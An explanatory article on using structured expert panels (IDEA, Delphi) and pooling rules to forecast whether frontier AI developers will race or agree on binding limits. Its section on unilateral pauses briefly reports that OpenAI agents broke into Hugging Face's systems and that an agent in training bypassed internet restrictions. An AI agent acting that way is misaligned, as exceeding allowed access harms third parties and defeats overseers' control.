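# Using expert judgement to forecast whether AI developers will compete or cooperate

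## What is being forecast, and why experts are asked

Forecasting by expert judgement means asking people who know a field to estimate the probability of an event, usually because there are too few past cases to calculate it. Engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades to forecast reactor failures and eruptions. A newer use is forecasting whether AI developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models, will compete or cooperate. Competition, or racing, here means choosing speed or scale to get ahead of rivals or keep up with them. Cooperation means that two or more developers accept a shared limit, or pool their work, in a way an outsider can verify.

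Whether AI developers are likely to compete or cooperate affects how governments should spend money. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to train inspectors and pay for tools that measure what happens inside a data centre. Both would be useful if the leading developers are likely to agree on limits within a year or two, but if a race is more likely, the same money may do more good in defences against accidents and misuse. The ministry should therefore budget differently if it thinks an agreement has a 40% chance rather than a 5% chance.

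### Why counting past cases does not work

There were almost no relevant events before 2026. In August of that year, OpenAI held back some work on its model Astra. *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, in Mint, described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back work for security reasons. There is no known case of leading developers agreeing to limit training, and a raw frequency of zero is useless as a forecast.

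Laplace's rule of succession, a standard fix for this problem, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials before dividing. If the count starts in 2023, there are four years without an agreement, so the rule gives a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, for the next year. If it starts in 2016, OpenAI's first full year, there are eleven such years, and the probability is 1/13, or about 8%. The earlier start date roughly halves the estimate, and forecasters can choose between the dates only by judgement. They also need judgement to decide whether to borrow a reference class (a set of past cases used to supply a starting frequency) from arms control or from industry safety bodies.

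Conditions have also changed in ways that make earlier years a poor guide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down makes sense now but made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months.

Planners also can't rely on company leaders' statements alone. On 25 September 2026, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Four days later he signed a White House accord on safety controls and, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Someone has to judge how much weight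 to give each of these actions. People who know the companies, the law and the politics should be better at this than a trend line, though this needs testing. Their answers also depend on how the questions are asked, which is why structured elicitation uses a fixed, recorded procedure, such as the IDEA protocol, to obtain probabilities and reasons from a panel.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

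**One developer pauses alone.** OpenAI did this twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own account dated 18 August, describes the first pause. After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller training runs. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and then all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, until it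 had confirmed the fix and tested further. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

None of this counts as cooperation, because no second developer accepted anything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic's position during the August pause was that it did not need to slow down. The case would have been harder to classify if Anthropic had followed the blogger thezvi's advice, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, to respond to the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra by delaying its own next top models. Two developers would then have been holding back in response to each other without a shared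 limit. Under the definition used here, those would still be two unilateral pauses, although a planner might welcome them as much as cooperation.

**Developers share safety work.** In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot evaluation of alignment, meaning whether models behave as their makers intend, and OpenAI published findings. This counts as sharing because the two companies pooled work and outsiders could see the result. The same year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that very few details of its mechanisms are public, so outsiders can verify that the agreement exists but almost nothing about the sharing itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned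 a joint standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It will count once it exists and the companies put work into it, though developers can share all their safety tests and still race each other.

**Developers accept a mutual binding limit.** This is the central case of cooperation, and nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 amounts to it. One form would be an agreement to stop development whenever a model crosses a set danger threshold. Many people inside the companies want something like this to be possible. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and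 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. But the statement asked for the means to slow down later rather than for a pause, and no company bound itself to anything. OpenAI's reply, which CNA quoted in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The statement is therefore evidence about willingness to accept a limit, not evidence that developers have accepted one.

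**Developers merge, or a state brings them together.** In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) before OpenAI does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. Such a program would be cooperation among the American developers that pooled their work in it, provided outsiders could verify the pooling, but competition between the United States and China. A forecast of "cooperation" that does not name the parties could therefore be both right and wrong about the same program.

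### Why the binding limit is the hard one

A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to those that do not, and the employees' statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" to keep going. Game theorists have formal accounts of this problem. Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, after which those companies take more interest in the practice. That mechanism may spread audits and tests, but it is less obvious how it would spread a limit on training, since the first company to adopt one falls behind its competitors.

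Antitrust law adds a second obstacle. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back output, divide markets or exchange sensitive commercial information, and an agreement to train less or release later looks much like holding back output. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from cooperating, even where the legal worry is not well founded. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Amodei's September plan treats some of the most useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

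So the probability of a binding limit depends heavily on what governments do, and it helps to estimate that part separately. As a purely illustrative example, suppose there is a 30% chance that Washington gives legal cover within the period, and the chance of an agreement is 40% if it does and 3% if it does not. The total is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 14%. If the first figure is 10% instead, the total falls to under 7%. An expert on AI companies who has no special insight into Washington could easily misjudge the first figure by that much.

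### Turning "will they race?" into a question

"Will they race?" has no date, no named parties and no test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by motive: an actor races if the aim of reaching AGI before others is what mainly drives its conduct. That is a reasonable definition for a philosophical argument, but no outsider can check a motive on a given day. It is easier to ask about an agreement, for example:

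*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI bring into force a written agreement that limits how fast or how far they may train their most capable models?*

The question needs resolution criteria, the written rule that settles whether the event happened:

1. At least two of the five must confirm in their own published documents that they have accepted the same limit. Separate pledges do not count, even if they match.
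2. The limit must cap computing power, capability or the rate of progress, or oblige the parties to stop at a stated trigger. Duties to test, audit, report or meet do not count.
3. A party that breaks the limit must face legal liability or a penalty written into the agreement.
4. A body that none of the parties controls must have enough access to check compliance.
5. First-hand documents decide. If they leave doubt, three judges, appointed before the question opens, settle it by majority vote. If the criteria are not all met by the deadline, the answer is no.

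Each of these choices is open to dispute. Amodei's November essay proposes speed limits in legislation. If Congress passed them, developers would be obeying a law rather than accepting an agreement, so the question would resolve to no even though the planner got much the same slowdown. A secret agreement would also resolve to no. The question excludes Chinese developers, who need a question of their own. It could also resolve to no without a race, because every developer on the list might slow down for its own reasons. A planner who wants to know the chance of a race has to ask about a visible sign of one separately, such as a developer publicly dropping a safety commitment and citing a rival's progress.

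The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows how the answer to a forecasting question can depend on its wording. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the text quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company must have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Suppose forecasters were asked whether, by 31 October 2026, at least two leading developers would sign a joint commitment to safety controls with outside audits, and whether at least two would accept a binding limit on development. Both are fair readings of "will they cooperate?", but under the accord the answer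 to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. The accord sets no limit on development, makes each company responsible for "its own technology" and cannot be enforced in court. At the signing President Trump called it "morally binding" and said there would probably be no second place in the contest over the technology.

### What the number means, and how to score it

The probability that an agreement comes into force in 2027 is a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat the year to see how often it happens. A forecaster who gives it 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the agreement comes into force.

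Two people can rationally hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence, so checking forecasts against what happens requires looking at many of them together. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. Calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who gives every event the same probability, equal to the average frequency, can be perfectly calibrated and still tell a planner nothing about which agreements are likely.

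The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards telling the cases apart. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% chance of "cooperation" by the end of October. With the same facts, that forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 under the wording about a binding limit and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 under the wording about safety controls.

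Once the wording is fixed, the score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A person who believes 10% should expect 0.09 if they say so, but 0.13 if they say 30%, perhaps to sound less gloomy about cooperation. Luck easily outweighs a difference of that size on a single question, so the difference shows up only over dozens of questions, and developers' agreements will not provide that many for years. Any track record for the experts therefore has to come mostly from other subjects, which assumes that skill there carries over to predicting what AI developers will do.

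## How a panel is questioned

After settling the wording of a question, organisers decide how to put it to the experts and how much each expert should see of the others' answers. If the experts meet and talk until they agree, the most senior or most confident person may sway the others. On a panel about AI developers, an employee of one of the companies might also hesitate to say aloud that the company will break a promise.

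In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately and anonymously instead of meeting. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts read it and answer again. There may be several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method for forecasting during the Cold War. In an early exercise, RAND asked a small group of specialists how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their estimates drew closer together over the rounds, but nobody could check them against an outcome. A panel can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement does not prove that the method works.

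### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modern version of Delphi with two rounds of estimates and a discussion between them. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) reports that organisers can run it remotely on a modest budget, and that researchers have used it in biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting as well as conservation.

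Each expert first studies the question, gathers evidence and gives a private estimate. Making the estimate before any discussion guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and asks the experts with the highest and lowest ones to explain their reasoning. The discussion should bring out evidence that some experts missed and show where they have read the question differently.

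Experts can make large mistakes when answering a question. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked a panel to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. One participant expected 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey tow, then admitted the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6. The survey found 0.14. Forecasts from a panel on AI developers could also differ widely if some experts understand "cooperation" as the White House accord and others as a limit on training.

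After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second and final estimate, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. The organisers then combine the final estimates with a formula, often a simple average.

Each estimate consists of answers to four questions, a format that Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested. Suppose the panel has to forecast the number of days in 2027 on which at least one leading developer has publicly halted training of its most capable models. The facilitator asks:

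1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

Organisers ask for the low and high limits before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set limits close to it. Asking for each limit separately makes experts look for reasons on both sides, which counters the habit of collecting only evidence that fits a first impression. To reduce overconfidence, organisers ask last how sure experts are of their interval. People asked for an interval they are 90% sure of usually make it too narrow, and they do better when they set the interval first and then judge how far to trust it.

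Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers have to rescale the intervals before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 0 days, an upper limit of 60 and a best guess of 14, with 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% interval, the organisers can use Hemming and colleagues' method and multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The upper limit becomes 14 + 46 × 80/60, or about 75 days. The lower limit falls below zero, so they set it to zero. If the expert had claimed only 50% confidence, the upper limit would have been about 88 days. Experts may give little thought to their confidence level, so they should see the rescaled interval and have the chance to correct it in the second round.

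When asking for the probability of a single event, such as a binding limit coming into force in 2027, organisers can drop the fourth question and ask only for lowest, highest and best estimates. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using this form to judge whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. An interval of 5% to 25% shows how firm an expert's opinion is, but the event either happens or does not, so no outcome can prove the interval right or wrong, and only the best estimate gets a Brier score.

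### Why the panel need not agree

IDEA does not require the experts to agree on one number. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to identify emerging issues in that field, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. A negotiated figure would also favour confident people, and evidence cited in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* suggests they are no more accurate than others on average.

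A consensus figure can also hide a disagreement that a planner needs to know about. Suppose five of nine experts put the chance of a binding limit at 2%, because they think antitrust law rules it out, and four put it at 40%, because they expect Congress to change the law. The average is about 19%, which nobody on the panel believes. The planner learns more from seeing both sets of answers and the legal question that divides the experts, since news from Congress would then show which experts to trust. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

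### Does it make answers more accurate?

The older evidence on Delphi is favourable. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve experiments in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of people who had not interacted, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five experiments, less accurate in one, and tied in two. But in many of these experiments, researchers asked students almanac questions with known answers, which is very different from asking specialists about the future.

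Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question on experts in three studies. In the first two, with 21 and 24 participants, specialists in epidemiology and public health predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step version also appeared to reduce overconfidence more than a three-question version that fixes the confidence level in advance. The estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be close to nothing.

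The reef study covers the whole protocol. In early 2016 Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. The researchers divided participants at random into eight groups and asked for forecasts of 14 quantities, including starfish density, river discharge and water temperature. They could score 13 of these, using an error measure on which zero is a perfect forecast.

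| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group average | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Share of groups' 80% intervals containing the truth (median) | 69% | 77% |

A group's final answer had an error 0.015 lower than one person's first answer. Averaging the first-round answers, without any discussion, accounted for 0.010 of that reduction, and the second round accounted for the rest. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so it cannot show whether the discussion helped or whether a second look would have been enough. Participants who changed their best guesses moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but when a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time. An organiser with little money should therefore recruit several people and average their answers before paying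 for a long discussion. Discussion may be more useful where experts are likely to interpret the question differently.

These tests provide little evidence about forecasts made years ahead. The reef panel finished on 4 April 2016, and the last results arrived six months later, on 5 October. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. The reef also had years of monitoring data, and some participants simply extrapolated from them. Hemming and colleagues say this raises questions about expert judgement when conditions differ sharply from earlier data, as they have among AI developers.

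They recommend holding back background data until the discussion. For the question about a binding limit, the organisers would collect first estimates before showing participants the 8% or 17% that Laplace's rule gives. News is harder to hold back. Reports of coral bleaching began to spread while the reef panel was at work, and participants raised their bleaching forecasts, even though many of the reports concerned the warmer northern reefs and the question was about southern ones. A panel on AI developers that met in the week of the White House accord would have been swayed in a similar way. Organisers can at least record the date of every answer and ask again a few weeks later.

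### What the procedure costs

AI risk modellers began using IDEA in 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and questioned a panel of human experts about one, which covered ransomware attacks against small companies. They told the experts to suppose that the hardest problem an AI system could solve was a given problem from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). The experts then estimated the number of attackers, the chance that each stage of an attack would succeed and the damage an attack would do.

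The model had ten such factors, each with five benchmark problems of increasing difficulty, so every expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with written reasons. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, which meant 400 numbers per person over two rounds for a single model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that each model requires up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the risk in question.

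The organisers gave the experts calibration exercises. During the discussion, superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, questioned the experts' reasoning. The organisers also supplied as much background information as they could, including base rates and incident reports, which is the opposite of what the reef researchers advise for the first round. Supplying this information makes sense if experts would otherwise have no basis for their estimates, but it makes anchoring more likely.

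Some answers still look like mistakes. Murray and colleagues report that one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without useful AI help, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every problem, from the easiest to the hardest. Tiredness may have contributed, given the number of questions. Because the procedure was expensive, the researchers also tried it with language models in place of experts.

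Asking a panel on AI developers fewer questions can avoid much of this burden. Splitting the chance of a binding limit by whether Washington gives legal cover, as in the earlier example, takes only three estimates per round. Asking about each possible pair among five developers would raise the number to 21. The extra detail is worthwhile only if the experts know enough to tell one pair from another.

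### Who should be on the panel

Good forecasters are hard to identify in advance. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, and the best performers were not people whom colleagues had recommended. Hemming and colleagues therefore count anyone who knows enough to understand the questions as an expert. Panels can also be small. The final groups of five to nine people did as well on average as all 58 combined, although the researchers advise recruiting 10 to 12 because some will drop out. Participants also dropped out when Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi to rank research questions for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). They invited 32 experts with backgrounds in academia, government, industry and nonprofits, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished.

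For forecasts about AI developers, the companies' own employees are the best-informed choice. They may know that their company is preparing a large training run or that talks with a rival have stalled, which outsiders can't learn from public documents. They are also the most awkward choice, because they have an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty with evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research, where the most informative data belongs to the companies, whose researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

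An employee's interests could bias a forecast of racing in either direction. One who dislikes regulation might overstate the chance of voluntary cooperation to make new laws look unnecessary. Another might overstate the chance that rivals will race, to justify their own company's speed. So organisers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

The mix of outsiders and employees on a panel can change the result considerably. Suppose six outsiders on a panel of nine put the chance of a binding limit at 8% and three employees put it at 28%. The average is about 15%, nearly double the outsiders' figure. With eight outsiders and one employee, it would be about 10%. The employees' estimate could be higher because of inside knowledge or self-interest, and it's impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

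Outsiders lack the private information, and they aren't always disinterested either. A researcher may depend on a developer's funding, and a campaigner for a pause has a public position to defend. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, so a developer should not run or pay for the panel.

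Pseudonyms make it easier for employees to be frank. Participants in the reef study chose code names and sent their comments to the facilitator, who circulated them by email each day. On a panel about AI developers, the facilitator would also need to remove details that could identify the writer, such as a remark about an unreleased model. Antitrust law is another reason to screen comments, because employees of rival companies might compare training plans or release dates. A lawyer could check the comments first, or the organisers could put each company's employees in a separate group.

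Pseudonyms conceal experts' interests, but other panel members need to know whether a confident claim about a company comes from someone who owns its shares. One solution is for all the experts to declare their employers, shareholdings, funding and public campaigning to the facilitator, who attaches only a broad label to each comment, such as "financial interest in a developer". At least two or three people should share each label, or it will identify the expert. The organisers can then publish the average forecast with and without the interested experts. If the average is 15% with them and 8% without them, a planner knows to ask what their higher forecasts are based on.

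A panel on a binding limit also needs antitrust lawyers, people who know how Congress and the White House work, and specialists in checking compliance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts on how to staff such panels for AI risk. Participants said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and the relevant field are rare. They thought some well-calibrated generalists might compete with specialists on certain questions, but perhaps not on highly technical ones. For example, a generalist may be good at forecasting whether two companies will sign an agreement by December but bad at judging whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run. Organisers could therefore give the legal questions to the lawyers and the company questions to people who follow the companies, which saves time but means that each estimate relies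 on fewer people.

### When a forecast changes the race

AI developers may respond to a panel's forecast, unlike the starfish on the reef. Suppose a company will keep negotiating a shared limit as long as it sees at least a 20% chance of success, and it currently puts the chance at 25%. If a respected panel publishes a figure of 5%, the company may lower its own estimate below 20% and leave the talks. The talks then fail partly because of the forecast, which gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the panel foresaw the outcome or helped cause it.

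A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip was growing steadily. The industry adopted it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to that pace. The expectation of a race could spread among AI developers in the same way. A forecast can also defeat itself, if an alarming estimate leads a government to offer legal cover or impose its own limits. It is unknown how strongly AI developers would react in either direction.

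Organisers can lower the risk by publishing conditional forecasts. Developers and governments may take a bare "14%" to mean that an agreement is hardly worth pursuing, whereas "3% without legal cover and 40% with it" shows them what would improve the odds. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional questions, because decision-makers can't easily tell from a single probability whether their own actions would change it.

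It also helps to ask the panel for two estimates, one assuming the forecast stays private and one assuming every developer reads it. If the two are far apart, the organisers could give the result to the ministry first and publish later. Until they publish, though, outsiders can't challenge the panel's reasoning. The organisers may also be tempted to withhold a result they dislike, so they should announce the publication date before the first round begins.

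## How separate probabilities are combined into one

The panel's final answers form a list of probabilities, but a planner usually wants a single number. A pooling rule is a formula that combines the list into one probability. Statisticians have proposed many such rules, which Genest and Zidek (1986) survey and classify in *Combining Probability Distributions*.

Suppose five experts give 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% as the chance that two leading developers will have a binding agreement in force by the end of 2027. Three common ways to combine these answers are the median, which gives 10%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 13.1% when converted back to a probability, and the mean, which gives 21.4%. A ministry that plans to start training inspectors once the chance reaches 20% would go ahead if it used the mean, but would wait if it used either of the other two.

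### The median, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here 10%. With an even number of experts, it is halfway between the two middle answers.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is an expert's probability and each *w* is that expert's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives (2 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 60)/5, or 21.4%.

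The logarithmic pool averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The pooled odds are the weighted geometric average of the experts' odds, *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ, which the organisers then convert back into a probability. The calculation is easier with logarithms, because the log of the pooled odds is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' log-odds.

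| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | +0.41 |

The log-odds average −1.895. That corresponds to odds of about 0.150, and 0.150/1.150 is 13.1%.

The two pools differ most in how they treat very low and very high answers. If the expert at 2% had said 0.01%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 21.4% to 21.0%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 13.1% to 4.9%. An answer of zero would take the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the other four experts believed. That gives one careless or stubborn person a veto, so organisers who use this pool should query any extreme answer before accepting it. The linear pool's weakness is its sensitivity to high answers, and the expert at 60% supplies 12 of its 21.4 percentage points. The median would stay at 10% even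 if the lowest answer fell to zero or the highest rose to 99%.

The choice between the median and the mean has made a large difference in real forecasts about AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at AI conferences in 2018 how many years it would be until there was an even chance of a broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was 106, because some people gave very long times.

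### What each rule preserves and what it loses

When all the experts give the same answer to a single question, all three rules leave it unchanged, but the rules behave differently when the organisers ask about several connected events. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur: a binding limit, a non-binding joint pledge, or no joint commitment. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives each outcome a third, which adds up to 100%. The medians are 25% each, which adds up to 75%. The logarithmic pool, applied to one outcome at a time, gives 32.5% each, or about 97% in total. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example with these numbers to argue for the linear pool.

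The organisers could rescale the logarithmic results to add up to 100%, but the chance of a binding limit would then rise to 33.3% merely because they had asked about the other two outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give another example. Two forecasters both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the logarithmic pool covers no rain, light rain and heavy rain, the combined chance of no rain is just over 51%, even though both forecasters said 50%. The linear pool avoids this problem because its figure for an event depends only on what the experts said about that event. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that this also stops an organiser from changing a result by adding or removing questions.

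The logarithmic pool handles news better than the linear pool. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that Washington provides legal cover, and a 50% chance of an agreement if it does. Another expert gives 20% and 10%. Washington then provides the cover. If both experts update and the organisers average their new answers, the linear pool gives a 30% chance of an agreement. If the organisers average the original forecasts first, they get a 50% chance of cover and a 21% chance of cover followed by an agreement, so updating on the news gives 21/50, or 42%. The logarithmic pool gives 25% in either order, as long as the organisers pool the probabilities of combined outcomes, such as "cover and an agreement". Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List value it partly because, without it, someone could influence the panel's figure by choosing when to release news.

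Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried, because on their view the mistake was to keep the experts' weights equal after the news. The expert who gave legal cover an 80% chance predicted the news better than the one who gave it 20%, and arguably deserves more weight afterwards. If that expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the linear pool gives exactly the 42% figure.

The linear pool can make events look related even when every expert thinks they are unrelated. Suppose two experts agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a 60% chance and the other gives each 20%. Their chances that both events happen are 36% and 4%, which average 20%. But the pooled chance of each event is 40%, so if the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 16%. The logarithmic pool keeps the events unrelated in this simple case, but it can also fail to do so when there are more outcomes.

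No rule can have every attractive property. Elkin and Pettigrew list four conditions that can't all hold together:

- If all the experts agree, the pooled figure matches theirs.
- The figure for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- No single expert decides the result regardless of the others.
- Pooling before news arrives gives the same result as pooling afterwards.

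The proof has two steps. First, any rule that meets the first two conditions must be a linear pool. Second, a linear pool can meet the fourth condition only by giving one expert all the weight, which breaks the third. But the first step requires more than two possible outcomes, as Dietrich and List note. For a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool meets all four conditions. Organisers face the conflict only when they ask about connected events, such as legal cover and an agreement.

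The choice also depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a panel on which one expert has all the relevant information and nobody knows which one. Averaging probabilities is then correct. A commenter on the post simulated a different panel, in which every expert follows the same stream of news but stops at a different moment. Experts who stop later tend to know more and give more extreme answers, and averaging log-odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities in many settings of the simulation. The second panel looks more like a group of people who follow AI companies. The commenter adds that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, medians and averaged log-odds have consistently beaten averaged probabilities on single yes-or-no questions.

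### Pushing the pooled figure away from 50%

A pooled forecast can be too cautious even if every expert is well calibrated. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute this partly to the probability scale ending at 0% and 100%. If the evidence supports 1%, an expert's estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but dozens of points too high, so random errors pull the arithmetic average towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, and the logarithmic pool arguably does too.

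Their other reason, which applies to all three rules, is that experts who know they are missing information sensibly hedge towards 50%. If five experts do this and each holds a different piece of evidence, the panel knows more than any one of them, but the pooled figure is still as close to 50% as one person's answer. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) likewise shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts does not behave like a forecast based on all the information behind them.

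Extremising corrects for this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. For a pooled probability *p*, the result is:

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

In the example, a factor of 1.5 takes the log-odds from −1.895 to −2.843, and the forecast from 13.1% to 5.5%.

Tests on political questions favour extremising. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) combined forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, using a rule that beat several widely used ones. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, the rule multiplies the averaged log-odds by a factor fitted to the data, and it beat the mean, the median and a logarithmic pool, among others. Baron and colleagues fitted factors to forecasts of international events from a study with about 2,000 participants. For people who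 rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best factor was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For the others it was 3.08 and 2.34, as one would expect if people who know less hedge more. Extremising the mean cut the Brier score by about 21% for the more expert group and 29% for the less expert one. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tested the factors on the same questions they had used to choose them.

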